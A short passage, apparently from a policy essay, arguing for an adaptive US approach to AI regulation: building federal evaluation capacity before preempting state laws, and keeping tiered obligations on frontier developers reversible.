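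Federal law could close off some of these choices. Khan warns that if Congress overrode state laws before federal evaluation methods existed, there would be a period with neither. Under an adaptive plan, Congress would build and test the federal system before overriding state laws. The Great American AI Act draft would do some of this by funding CAISI, but it would also limit what states could do in the meantime.

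A pathway needs to be reversible too, in case the frontier becomes more concentrated. If uncovered developers stayed 18 months behind for two years, a regulator could reduce the middle tier's duties to the short reports alone. Those reports cost little and would show if the followers began to catch up again.
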